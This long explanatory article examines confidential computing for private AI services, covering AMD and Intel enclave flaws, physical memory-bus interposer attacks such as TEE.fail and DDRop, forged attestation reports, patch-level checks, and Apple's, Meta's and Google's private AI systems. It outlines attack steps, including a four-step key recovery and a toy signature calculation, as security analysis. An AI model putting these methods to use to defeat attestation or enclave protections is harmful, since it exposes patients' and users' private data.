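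Finding every leak is harder because a triage service may also search a database for similar cases or reuse work from an earlier prompt, and each operation can access different memory for different patients. The service's code also comes from many libraries that change often. Hornetz and colleagues argue that excluding side channels shifts the burden to developers, who lack practical tools even to measure the leaks. *SNPeek* (2025), a toolkit for tracing side channels on AMD machines, adds that existing defences either protect only particular programs or are too slow.

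Software can close a known leak, as the chipmakers say, but a hospital that buys a finished service can't rewrite the model company's tokeniser. Attestation shows the hospital which program is running, but not whether the program's memory use reveals the notes. An auditor could use tools like TDXRay and SNPeek to test the measured version before the hospital approves it, and would have to repeat the test after major software updates.

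### Severity scores and the state of the patches

The makers' severity scores run from 0 to 10. The table lists the server chips and the position in early December 2026.

| Attack | Chips affected | Maker's score | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the scoring version | Released June to December 2025 |
| Fabricked | AMD EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | 5.9 | Released November and December 2025 |
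| BreakFAST | AMD EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005; one of its two flaws also affects 7003 | 8.5 and 5.9 | Released November and December 2025 |
| Staleus | AMD EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 | 4.0 | Released November and December 2025 |
| Mior | Confirmed on AMD EPYC 9135; Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected | Not reported | Secure Processor firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
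| Skyfall | AMD EPYC | Not reported | Microcode dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |
| TDXRay | Intel processors with TDX | None given | No hardware patch; Intel recommends software changes |

A hospital shouldn't rank these risks by score alone. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates StackWarp as causing no loss of confidentiality, although Zhang and colleagues used it to recover a private key. AMD's scores for Fabricked and Staleus also count only loss of integrity, although the researchers report reading guests' memory with both attacks. Only the more serious BreakFAST flaw is scored as severely damaging both confidentiality and integrity. AMD (2026) says this flaw could let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor.

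A released fix also has to be installed before it protects anyone. AMD sends platform firmware to server manufacturers, which turn it into BIOS updates for their own machines, and the cloud operator then has to install them. The fixes for the first four attacks reached manufacturers before the researchers published, so customers whose operators updated promptly were protected by the time of publication.

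### Reading the patch level in the report

A cloud customer can't install firmware updates, but it can refuse to send data to machines that lack them. AMD's attestation report lists separate version numbers for components such as the Secure Processor's firmware and the microcode, the CPU's updatable instructions. For many flaws, AMD publishes the lowest safe version number.

For the standard EPYC 9005, a report needs a microcode value of at least 81 to rule out StackWarp. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) sets the minimum firmware value for Fabricked at 5. If the triage server reports microcode 81 and firmware 4, it has the StackWarp fix but not the Fabricked fix, so the hospital's key service should withhold the patient's key. AMD publishes the values in base 16, where 81 is written as 51, and a policy that read 51 as a decimal number would admit unsafe machines.

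Version numbers don't cover every fix. On 24 September 2026, AMD removed the report values from its BreakFAST notice without giving a reason, and its Staleus notice has never listed any. AMD fixed both flaws in the same platform packages as Fabricked, so a machine that meets the Fabricked minimum may well have all three fixes. But AMD sometimes distributes parts of an update separately, as it did for Mior, so the firmware number doesn't prove that the operator installed the whole package.

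AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that requires physical access to exploit. The fix left one component's version number unchanged on the EPYC 7003, so a policy that compares only version numbers would not detect the fix. AMD instead lists a separate bit in the report for customers to check.

### Forged reports and old keys

The check works only if the customer can trust the report. In Mior's attestation test, the attacker changed the guest's measurement, and the Secure Processor then signed the report. If the report's version numbers are still correct, a customer who accepts only fixed firmware will reject the machine. But an attacker who can run code on the Secure Processor, which AMD says BreakFAST might allow, might also be able to falsify the version numbers, or copy the signing key and forge reports on another computer.

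AMD limits this danger by tying the signing key to the firmware version. If an attacker steals the key from a machine with firmware 4, a customer who requires version 5 will reject any report signed with that key, even if the attacker writes "5" in the report.

If a fix doesn't raise any of the version numbers that go into the key, the key stays the same. The attacker can keep using the stolen copy after the update, and the hospital can't distinguish a forged report from a real one until AMD revokes the key's certificate or releases an update that changes the key. In a diversion attack, the key can come from a single compromised machine anywhere, not only from the hospital's own server. AMD's notices on Fabricked and BreakFAST cover firmware updates but don't mention revoking keys.

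Changing the version also wouldn't help if the attacker had stolen the chip's underlying secret, because every later key depends on it. The customer would then have to stop accepting reports from that chip.

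## Attacks by someone with physical access

A hospital can refuse to release a patient's key to a server with outdated firmware, but no firmware update stops an attacker who attaches a device to the server's memory. One such device is an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot on the main circuit board. Every signal between the processor and that module passes through it.

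Someone listening through an interposer doesn't have the encryption key, but can see the addresses the processor reads and writes and the encrypted data at each one. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that the addresses alone reveal a program's memory access patterns, because they cross the wiring unencrypted. The encrypted data reveals more, because AES-XTS lets a listener recognise repeated values.

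An active interposer also changes the signals. It can redirect a read or write to the wrong location, or block a write. The processor then reads old data, which still decrypts correctly, because current server memory doesn't guarantee that a read returns the latest write.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Weakness it exploits | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Listens | Repeated values look the same | Under $1,000 |
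| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | No integrity or freshness against physical attackers | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Listens | Repeated values look the same | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | Drops writes | No freshness | $159 |

### WireTap and Battering RAM

The first two attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. WireTap took less than 45 minutes to recover a key that signs Intel SGX reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs in enclaves, and received the network's secret seed.

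Battering RAM, from a team including researchers at KU Leuven, creates address aliases after Intel's startup check for aliases finishes. According to Intel (2025), this gave the team arbitrary read and write access to SGX-protected memory. Intel says its optional cryptographic integrity mode provides additional protection against aliases. It lists that mode for its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, while the research used older, third-generation machines.

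### TEE.fail: recovering a key from repeated values

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the listening attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate they cite of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. It included an outdated logic analyser, an instrument that records digital signals. They assembled the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

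The attack on Intel's processors has four steps:

1. **Placing the data.** Intel requires at least eight memory modules, with 16 channels between them, but the equipment can watch only one channel. The attacker works out which addresses use that channel and changes the host's operating system so that it puts the enclave's data there.
2. **Forcing it onto the wiring.** The processor normally keeps recent data in its caches, out of the interposer's reach. The attacker empties the caches and pauses the enclave at chosen moments, so the processor has to fetch the data from memory.
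3. **Building a dictionary.** When the enclave signs something, it uses a table of precomputed values. The attacker records what each entry looks like when encrypted.
4. **Reading the secret.** Each signature uses a new secret number, *k*. The signing program splits *k* into short pieces and looks each one up in the table. By matching the encrypted values to the dictionary, the attacker recovers *k* piece by piece.

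Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the private key from a single signature. A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *z* is the hash of the signed message, *d* is the private key and *n* is a fixed public number, then:

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

Rearranging gives the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *z*) mod *n*

Suppose, with unrealistically small numbers, that *n* = 23, *r* = 9, *s* = 18 and *z* = 4, and the attacker learns that *k* = 5. Then *sk* − *z* is 86, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 23. The inverse of 9 is 18, because 9 × 18 = 162, which leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 17 by 18 gives 306, which leaves a remainder of 7, so the private key is 7.

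Chuang and colleagues recovered the key of an Intel enclave that certifies the keys used to sign SGX and TDX reports. They used it to certify their own signing keys, which let them sign any report they liked, on any computer. The machine they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so a policy requiring current firmware would not have excluded it. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes and that one forged report passed verification even though its measurements were nonsense.

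On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team recovered a private key from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, running in a confidential virtual machine. That key doesn't sign AMD's attestation reports, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could forge them. But the attack worked despite AMD's ciphertext hiding and OpenSSL's constant-time code, which defend against software attacks but don't stop a device on the wiring from recognising repeated values.

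### Passing NVIDIA's check without protection

The stolen Intel key also let Chuang and colleagues defeat the check on NVIDIA GPUs without attacking a GPU. Customers rely on the processor's report to identify the program using the GPU, and the team could forge that report.

Researchers took a genuine GPU attestation report from a different computer and presented it as their own. They then ran a programming notebook and a front end for a language model without an enclave, yet both passed NVIDIA's attestation.

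An attacker could do the same to the hospital. The forged processor report would describe the approved loader, and the borrowed GPU report would be authentic. The hospital's key service would release the patient's key to a program running in ordinary memory, where the attacker could read the notes and change the triage score.

### DDRop: making the processor read old data

Unlike attacks that steal secrets by listening to memory traffic, DDRop changes what the processor reads. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), the researchers describe it as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. DDR5's new command format had blocked the technique used in Battering RAM.

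DDR5 modules check each command for transmission errors and report any error to the processor over a separate wire. The DDRop interposer introduces an error in a write command, then blocks the report. The module discards the write, but the processor continues as if it had succeeded, so the old data stays in memory. Parts cost $159 per device when building ten, excluding assembly and development. De Meulemeester and colleagues say the interposer takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

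The attack on TDX targets the encrypted tables that translate a guest's private addresses into physical ones. The attacker runs a guest and leaves prepared encrypted data in a page of its memory. The host then has the TDX Module turn that page into a new address table. The module writes empty entries to the table, but the interposer drops those writes, so the prepared data remains and decrypts into entries that the attacker chose. In every attempt, the attacker's guest could then map its memory onto any location in the server, including other guests' memory and the module's own records.

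De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways. The first was to turn on debugging for another customer's running guest. TDX keeps a record for each guest that includes its debug setting. The attacker doesn't have the victim's key, so anything they write to the victim's record decrypts to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debugging on. If attempts are independent, five give a 97% chance of at least one success. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation report doesn't change.

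This attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity, which relies on the ownership bit. In the optional cryptographic integrity mode, checking the memory tags detects data written under another guest's key.

The second result is a forged measurement, which is possible in both modes. The attacker starts a malicious guest and changes the guest's record. Because that record is encrypted with the guest's own key, the attacker can write any measurement into it, such as that of the approved triage loader. When the guest requests a report, the TDX Module signs the false measurement.

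Cryptographic integrity would therefore protect an already running triage service from the first attack, but it wouldn't stop the hospital from sending the next patient's key to an impostor. The forged report also comes from a genuine, fully updated Intel machine, and the attacker doesn't need to steal a signing key. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with AMD's protected guests too, but they demonstrate forged reports only on Intel TDX.

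### Whether protection from the operator fails

Critics can turn these results into a short argument against confidential computing:

1. Vendors sell confidential computing as protection from the operator.
2. The operator has physical access to its machines.
3. Someone with physical access can defeat the protection.
4. Therefore, confidential computing doesn't protect customers from the operator.

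The third premise has the strongest support, because several teams have broken Intel's and AMD's designs with cheap equipment. The companies' replies concern the first premise. Intel says such attacks are outside the protection AES-XTS offers, as its engineers wrote in 2021, and that it won't issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws). Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position for DDR5. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

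The makers are right about what their technical documents promise, but their advertising promises more. Intel (2026) advertises its products as providing "end-to-end protection for sensitive AI workloads". *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes enclaves as able to keep a cloud provider from seeing what a customer computes, and most customers would understand the offer that way. In addition, TEE.fail works by intercepting signals on the memory wiring, which the Confidential Computing Consortium counts among the basic attacks that enclaves should address.

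The makers' reply doesn't refute the conclusion either, because if enclaves don't cover physical attacks and the operator can carry them out, the customer has to trust the operator not to. Chuang and colleagues likewise advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider.

Cloud providers can be defended by disputing the second premise. A provider has physical access as a company, but few of its employees can get to a particular server. The Ritual engineer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Dividing duties among employees makes an attack harder still, because DDRop requires control of the hypervisor and BIOS as well as the interposer. An accomplice would be needed by both a technician who can open a server but can't administer its software and an administrator who never enters the building.

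Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, assume that a provider caught attacking its own machines would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This assumption is plausible for a large provider with thousands of customers, but less convincing for a small hosting company or for a theft the provider expects nobody to discover.

The argument therefore holds if "operator" means the company acting deliberately, since the company can send both the technician and the administrator. It doesn't hold for every employee, because an administrator with only remote access must still get past the enclave's defenses against software attacks, which work to the extent that they have no exploitable flaws.

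### An insider, a tampered shipment and a legal order

A dishonest technician needs only one short visit because, according to De Meulemeester and colleagues, the rest of the attack runs in software once the interposer is in place. A technician who replaces faulty memory modules every day could fit one without doing anything unusual, and the technician's accomplice could be an outside group that has already broken into the management console. Guards and cameras make this riskier for the technician, but they are better at keeping strangers out than at checking what an authorised technician plugs in. In their reply, the makers leave this risk entirely to the provider.

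If the device arrives inside the hardware, guards are even less useful, and inspecting deliveries would help more. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers think attackers could tamper with memory modules during manufacturing or shipping. The provider's own staff would then install the altered module. The attacker would still need control of the host's software, and would have to predict where the module would end up or tamper with many of them.

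A government could use a legal order to make the provider let its agents in, and guards and divided duties offer no protection against that. The Ritual engineer stresses national security letters, which are secret demands from the US government. It issued more than 11,000 of them in 2023, but the risk to patient notes is smaller than that number suggests because US law limits the letters to records such as subscriber and billing details. Other orders can cover the content of communications.

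An enclave can still make such an order harder to carry out. A provider that can read the notes can hand them over quietly, but if it can't read them, someone has to install hardware and operate the host, and each additional person might object or tell the press. The survey quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on the transparency of Google's firmware before joining Apple, as saying that the purpose of confidential computing is to make forced disclosure "technically too expensive". She considers removing the host from the trusted base a bad goal, because no security layer has ever been completely secure.

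### Use outside laboratories

When The Hacker News covered TEE.fail in October 2025, there was no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues likewise describe DDRop as a research attack. The demonstrations against blockchain services used test networks or systems that weren't in production.

That is only mildly reassuring, because a victim might never notice an attack. Listening doesn't change anything in memory, a forged report passes the normal checks, and DDRop's debugging attack restores what it altered. DDRop's designs and firmware are also public, so a later attacker wouldn't have to repeat the development work.

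Blockchain networks that let anyone run a server were the most exposed, because an attacker could buy a machine and attack it at home. All the validators on Secret Network shared a master key, which Chuang and colleagues recovered by extracting a private key from a single node's enclave, without using Intel's signing keys. According to the Ritual engineer, every network that published a response either already restricted who could run a server or began doing so.

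### Encryption that guarantees freshness

Encryption that varies with every write would defeat TEE.fail, because the attacker's dictionary would no longer match anything, but it would not necessarily stop DDRop. If the counter that varies the encryption is stored in the same memory as the data, an attacker who drops both writes leaves the old value with its old counter, and the two still match. To detect this, the processor has to keep its own up-to-date record, such as the root of early SGX's integrity tree.

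Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption engine, so current servers can't get this protection through an update and will stay vulnerable until someone replaces them. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes was not realistic as of 2026. Programmers could add random data to sensitive values, but The Hacker News reports that software countermeasures are likely to be expensive. They also wouldn't prevent dropped writes.

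One research design, *YAVIN* (2026), puts trusted hardware in the memory as well as the processor. The two share cryptographic state and authenticate their messages to each other, so a missing write should cause their states to stop matching. This would require new memory modules as well as new processors. In November, Amir (2026) reported on physical protection built into AMD's silicon in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. The article appears to concern AMD's Versal programmable chips, not its EPYC server processors, and protecting the inside of a chip wouldn't secure the wiring to separate memory modules.

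### Checking where a machine is

Until the hardware changes, customers can try to accept only machines in guarded buildings. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that owns a server signs a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The hospital compares that identifier with the one in the attestation report, which adds about 5 milliseconds. If an attacker steals a key from a server at home, Intel's certificate still ties the key to that server's processor, so a report forged with the key fails the comparison.

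Several similar schemes exist. AMD can issue a cloud provider its own report-signing keys, and Intel has Platform Ownership Endorsements. The Ritual engineer wrote that Intel's tools for these endorsements had not shipped, but *TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, describes them as part of Intel's attestation software. Rezabek and colleagues instead link the enclave's report to a Trusted Platform Module, a security component that records how the host started and carries a certificate from the cloud provider. They built a prototype on Intel servers rented from Google. Their method can't yet work the same way on AMD's processors, which, unlike Intel's, don't record later software measurements.

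When the Ritual engineer compared cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon signed evidence that a workload was running on their clouds. Google did not do this for ordinary confidential virtual machines but was reportedly working on it. Smaller hosts such as OVH offered nothing comparable. Proof of Cloud, a separate alliance, sends people to confirm where particular machines are. This is hard for a large fleet, and the alliance's planned automated checks were not yet running.

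A location check is most useful if the hospital distrusts the model company but trusts the cloud provider. It can show that the triage service is running in the provider's data centre and not on a server in the model company's office.

### Hardware inventories and revoked keys

The hospital could go further and release keys only to a list of individual processors in buildings it considers safe. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services were introducing such lists, and Apple publishes a ledger of the hardware behind its private AI service. But these lists don't show what is connected to a processor, because fitting an interposer leaves the processor's identifier unchanged. The operator therefore also needs an inventory of memory modules, seals on the cases and regular inspections.

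Intel can revoke a stolen key's certificate once someone discovers the theft. *TEE Anchor* notes that this may take time, because the victim has to report the theft and wait for the chipmaker to act, whereas an organisation can withdraw its own endorsement immediately. The owner of an Intel server can also reset it, which gives the machine a new identity and invalidates endorsements of the old one. But if the interposer is still in place, the attacker could steal the new key too. A DDRop attack may involve no stolen key, so the hospital would have to stop trusting the machine itself, and it could do that only after someone found the device.

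## Letting outsiders check a private AI service

A hospital can keep its own list of approved programs and processors and give its keys only to machines that match it. A patient who asks a phone to summarise a discharge letter has no such list. The phone has to pick a server automatically, and the company that wrote the phone's software often runs the server too.

Apple lets outsiders check its cloud AI service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), through what it calls verifiable transparency. Apple records the measurement of every version of the server software in a public log and publishes the software for anyone to inspect. Users' devices send data only to servers whose attested measurement appears in the log. According to *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 post introducing the service, researchers must be able to confirm that the software they inspected is the software handling real requests.

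### Policies, audit certificates and open source code

A privacy policy describes what a company intends to do with people's data, but outsiders usually can't check whether the company does it. In Apple's example, a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, records thousands of them while engineers troubleshoot a fault. The company could break its policy this way by accident, and no researcher could detect it.

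To issue an audit certificate, an outside firm examines a company's procedures over a past period. The *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* covers how Apple set up PCC servers between May 2025 and April 2026, and concludes that Apple's controls were effective. It gives no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services, and a phone can't use an audit of a past period to check what a server is running now. The audit is still useful because attestation may not reveal that someone tampered with a server before Apple installed it.

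Open source code alone doesn't show which program a company is running, so Apple combines publishing its software with attestation. It publishes every production build of PCC as a compiled program, but releases source code for only some security-critical parts.

The log has to be append-only, so that Apple can add entries but can't quietly remove them. In a simple version, each new entry changes a summary hash *H* of the whole log:

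*H*ₙ = hash(*H*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

If Apple deleted the 40th of 100 entries, every later hash would change, and anyone who had saved a recent one would notice.

### Apple's five requirements

| Requirement | Meaning | Main means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | The server uses a request only to answer it, then keeps nothing | The software deletes each request after answering. The server creates new random disk keys at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable |
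| Enforceable guarantees | Privacy depends on technical limits that outsiders can analyse | The server runs only code that Apple has signed for it. Load balancers don't have the keys to decrypt requests |
| No privileged runtime access | Apple's engineers can't get at user data, even during an outage | The software has no remote login, debugger or general logging. Only metrics defined in advance can leave the server |
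| Non-targetability | An attacker can't pursue one user's data without attacking the system broadly | Another company's relay hides the user's internet address, and anonymous tokens take the place of an account |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run it | Devices refuse any server whose measurement isn't in the log |

Apple built the original servers from its own chips and a cut-down version of its phone operating system. It made the whole machine inspectable and removed the tools an administrator would use to look inside, whereas Intel TDX shuts the host out of an enclave.

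Apple's threat model also includes a skilled attacker with physical access, whom AMD and Intel largely exclude from theirs. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components before sealing the case and activating a tamper switch. Several teams check the server again at the data centre, with an outside observer present, before Apple issues the server's certificate. Apple accepts that an attacker might still break into a few servers, and relies on non-targetability to limit what the attacker would gain.

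The first requirement has loosened. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, shows that Apple's security guide now lists an agent with "bounded cross-request state". An assistant has to remember the start of a conversation to be useful, but a promise to limit what is kept between requests is weaker than a promise to delete everything after each answer.

### One request from phone to answer

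Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, the most detailed independent account of PCC. They found that the device proofreads text locally but uses PCC to summarise it. The device doesn't show users which it is using, and it has no setting to keep all processing local.

If the patient asks for a summary of the discharge letter, the request goes through these steps:

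1. The phone identifies itself to Apple and gets a reusable token showing that it may use PCC.
2. The phone contacts Apple again through the relay, presents the reusable token and gets a batch of one-time tokens.
3. Apple's load balancer offers a small set of servers that are likely to be free. It has no information about who is asking.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its measurement with the public log.
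5. The phone encrypts the letter and the reusable token so that only those servers can decrypt them, attaches a one-time token and sends everything through the relay. The relay sees the phone's internet address but can't read the letter. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token but doesn't see the address.
6. One server decrypts the letter, checks the reusable token, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the letter.

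Apple knows who the patient is in the first step but shouldn't be able to link that identity to the tokens in later steps. It uses blind signatures to prevent this link. The phone scrambles a token before Apple signs it, then removes the scrambling from the signature.

In a toy version, the public numbers are 33 and 3, and Apple's private number is 7. The phone chooses a token, 5, and a secret number, 2:

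Phone sends: 5 × 2³ mod 33 = 7

Apple signs: 7⁷ mod 33 = 28

Phone unscrambles: 28 × 17 mod 33 = 14

Anyone can check: 14³ mod 33 = 5

The phone multiplies 28 by 17 to undo the 2, because 2 × 17 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33. When the phone later presents the token 5 with the signature 14, Apple can confirm that it signed the token, but it saw only 7 and 28 when it signed. Almost any other token would also have produced 7 with a different secret number, so Apple can't tell which phone the token came from.

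### How the live service differed from its documentation

Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the published protocol. They also found that answers didn't depend on a user's earlier requests. This is what we would expect if Apple deletes user data as promised, although a server that secretly stored copies and never used them would pass the same test.

The tokens did not behave as documented. A one-time token worked between two and five times before the service rejected it. The service also accepted tokens copied from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation says the service checks that both kinds of token belong together. The servers still accepted a reusable token after the team blanked out its signature.

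Most of these flaws weaken Apple's control over who uses PCC but don't expose anyone's letters. One does affect privacy, because Apple adds a number to each one-time token that can link it to the reusable token, and so link a user's requests to one another. Only the server that processes the request receives all the parts needed to do this, so an attacker would first have to compromise that server.

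The missing signature check matters more for verifiable transparency, because Apple's published source code contains the check. Someone who read only the source would have been wrong about how the live service behaved. Researchers also can't rebuild PCC's software from source and compare the results, so they have to analyse compiled programs without the names that would help explain them, which Apple has removed.

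### The extension to Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple began running some PCC requests on Google's machines. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that its newest models, built with technology behind Google's Gemini, needed NVIDIA GPUs for the hardest tasks. The servers run those GPUs in confidential mode, alongside Intel TDX and Google's Titan chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, describe Titan as the root of trust that helps protect the machine's startup. Apple still controls the PCC software, and its devices trust only versions it has approved.

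Confidential computing normally tries to exclude the host's software from the trusted computing base. Apple includes it because it doesn't want to rely on TDX alone against side channels, such as the one in TDXRay, and other attacks from outside the virtual machine. Apple therefore applies its publication and no-access rules to everything from the firmware to the application. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla say the two companies built open-source host software for outsiders to inspect.

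Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. The ledger would exclude a server that an attacker had broken at home with TEE.fail. Like other hardware inventories, though, it wouldn't reveal a device like DDRop's on a listed machine.

For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires attestation from at least two roots of trust belonging to independent vendors. An attacker who stole Intel's keys, for example, would also need to defeat a second vendor's chip. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would not be enough. Whether that is true depends on which roots Apple pairs for each component, which its announcement doesn't specify. If one of them is Google's Titan chip, the arrangement gives less protection against Google, which also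 runs the data center.

NVIDIA tells users that "not even the system's builders" can look at their data. Apple was more cautious in its announcement, saying that the Google machines would reach full protection gradually over a summer preview. People who used the service in June may have had weaker protection than the finished design offers.

### Meta's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute

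Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users use AI on their messages, for example to summarise them. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a text-only private chat with Meta's assistant that runs on the same system and a planned feature called Side Chat that would bring the assistant into existing conversations. Private AI Compute is Google's own service, separate from the Google machines that run Apple's PCC.

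| Service | Who runs the machines | Hardware protection | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCC on Apple chips | Apple | Apple's own chips and operating system | Every production build and some source code |
| PCC on Google Cloud | Google, with software controlled by Apple | Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan | All compiled programs, under Apple's commitment; open-source host software |
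| Private Processing | Meta | AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA GPUs | Partly open to inspection, but hard to reproduce |
| Private AI Compute | Google | Google's own enclave design | Neither source code nor compiled programs |

The last entry comes from *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative to these services and concludes that Google's privacy claims are difficult to verify. Google helped build inspectable software for Apple, so the obstacle to publishing its own is probably not technical.

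Meta's system has had the most revealing published audit. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems found before launch, eight of them of high severity. Several would have let an attacker get around the protection while the attestation report still looked correct:

- The server loaded a settings file after the chip had taken its measurement. A Meta insider could have used the file to load extra code that copied every message.
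- The hypervisor supplied the tables that describe a machine's hardware, and the measurement didn't cover them. A malicious host could have listed a fake device and given it access to the guest's memory.
- WhatsApp read the security patch level from the attestation report instead of from AMD's signed certificate, so compromised old firmware could have claimed to be up to date.
- The report contained nothing unique to the connection. An attacker who broke into one enclave could have saved its report and encryption keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server.

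Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. To prevent reports from being reused, Meta added a random number from the user's connection. However, SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) later listed Private Processing among the systems affected by diversion attacks.

Trail of Bits concludes that enclaves can support private AI if developers handle the details rigorously, and it attributes the flaws to Meta's implementation rather than to the idea. The audit supports that conclusion, but it also shows that a valid attestation report proves little until someone has checked what the measurement doesn't cover. Trail of Bits expects other services to repeat the same mistakes.

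### The objection from encrypted messaging

With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation have the keys to read it. WhatsApp's servers carry these messages but can't decrypt them. An AI feature that runs on a server, however, needs the readable text.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, argues in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) that enclaves don't resolve this conflict. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on a phone than about AI that needs a company's server. They point out that end-to-end encryption mathematically guarantees that the company can't access messages, and question whether enclaves on a server solve the problem.

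Knodel, another critic, notes in a set of slides that end-to-end encryption relies on mathematical problems that are hard to solve, whereas an enclave relies on the design of a chip. Both also depend on a hardware supply chain, so the security of encrypted messaging has never depended on mathematics alone. But a messaging company that wants to read ordinary encrypted messages has to get into a user's phone or change its software, while a company running an enclave already has the machine in its own building.

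dkg, in *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, makes this point about Meta, calling the foundations of confidential computing shaky against so powerful an adversary. The post recommends running the AI on the user's own device. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages* adds that people treat AI assistants as personal tools even though companies own them and control access to the data. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) goes further and asks whether such systems will be working for their users at all.

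Consent is another difficulty. EFF wants AI on a device to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, and wants users to have an accessible way to turn it off. But when one person in a conversation opts in, the other person's messages go to the server too. If a patient writes to a friend about a diagnosis and the friend asks the AI for a summary, the patient may never know that the message was sent there.

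The companies' best answer is that people want AI that a phone can't run, and that the usual alternative is a server whose operator can read everything. Apple doesn't claim that PCC offers full end-to-end encryption, which it says isn't an option when a large model has to read the request. In *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, Barczentewicz defends private AI services because lawsuits could expose intimate conversations with a chatbot, and someone who fears exposure may not ask about a worrying symptom. A company's promise is not enough to remove that fear, so the technical protection has value.

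That answer is convincing for a chatbot, because a patient asking about a symptom would otherwise send the question to an ordinary server. It's much weaker for messages between people, which already had stronger protection, because the AI feature adds a place where someone might read them. Private Processing handles both chatbot questions and messages between people, so it can improve privacy for WhatsApp's assistant but reduce it for conversations.

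### A malicious update that Apple logs properly

Suppose Apple, or someone who controls its signing process, releases a version of PCC that copies discharge letters to an outside address. If its measurement is in the log, every phone will accept it. The log makes the release public, but being listed there doesn't mean the software is safe.

Researchers may not be able to examine the new version right away either. Apple promises to publish each build within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. A malicious version could therefore handle requests for weeks before anyone outside Apple could inspect it, and discovering the copying later wouldn't recover the letters.

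Apple would still have left permanent evidence against itself. That strongly deters a company that sells privacy, but is less of a deterrent to someone who has stolen Apple's signing keys and doesn't mind being discovered later. A hospital can avoid this risk by approving each version before releasing its own keys, but phone users can't because they rely on whatever Apple has logged.

### A log that nobody reads

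*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) studies smaller companies that sell AI services in enclaves and publish much of their code. In early November, an attacker ran malicious code inside the enclave of one of them, NEAR AI, by combining a flaw in the company's own software with an administration route that had no password.

A company called teemoon had reviewed every NEAR AI release since July, and in August it warned that the administration routes needed no password. But it missed the flaw that let outsiders reach those routes, and it missed that one of them could run new code. At another company, Venice, four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, failed to find a flaw that would let an insider read the model's answers.

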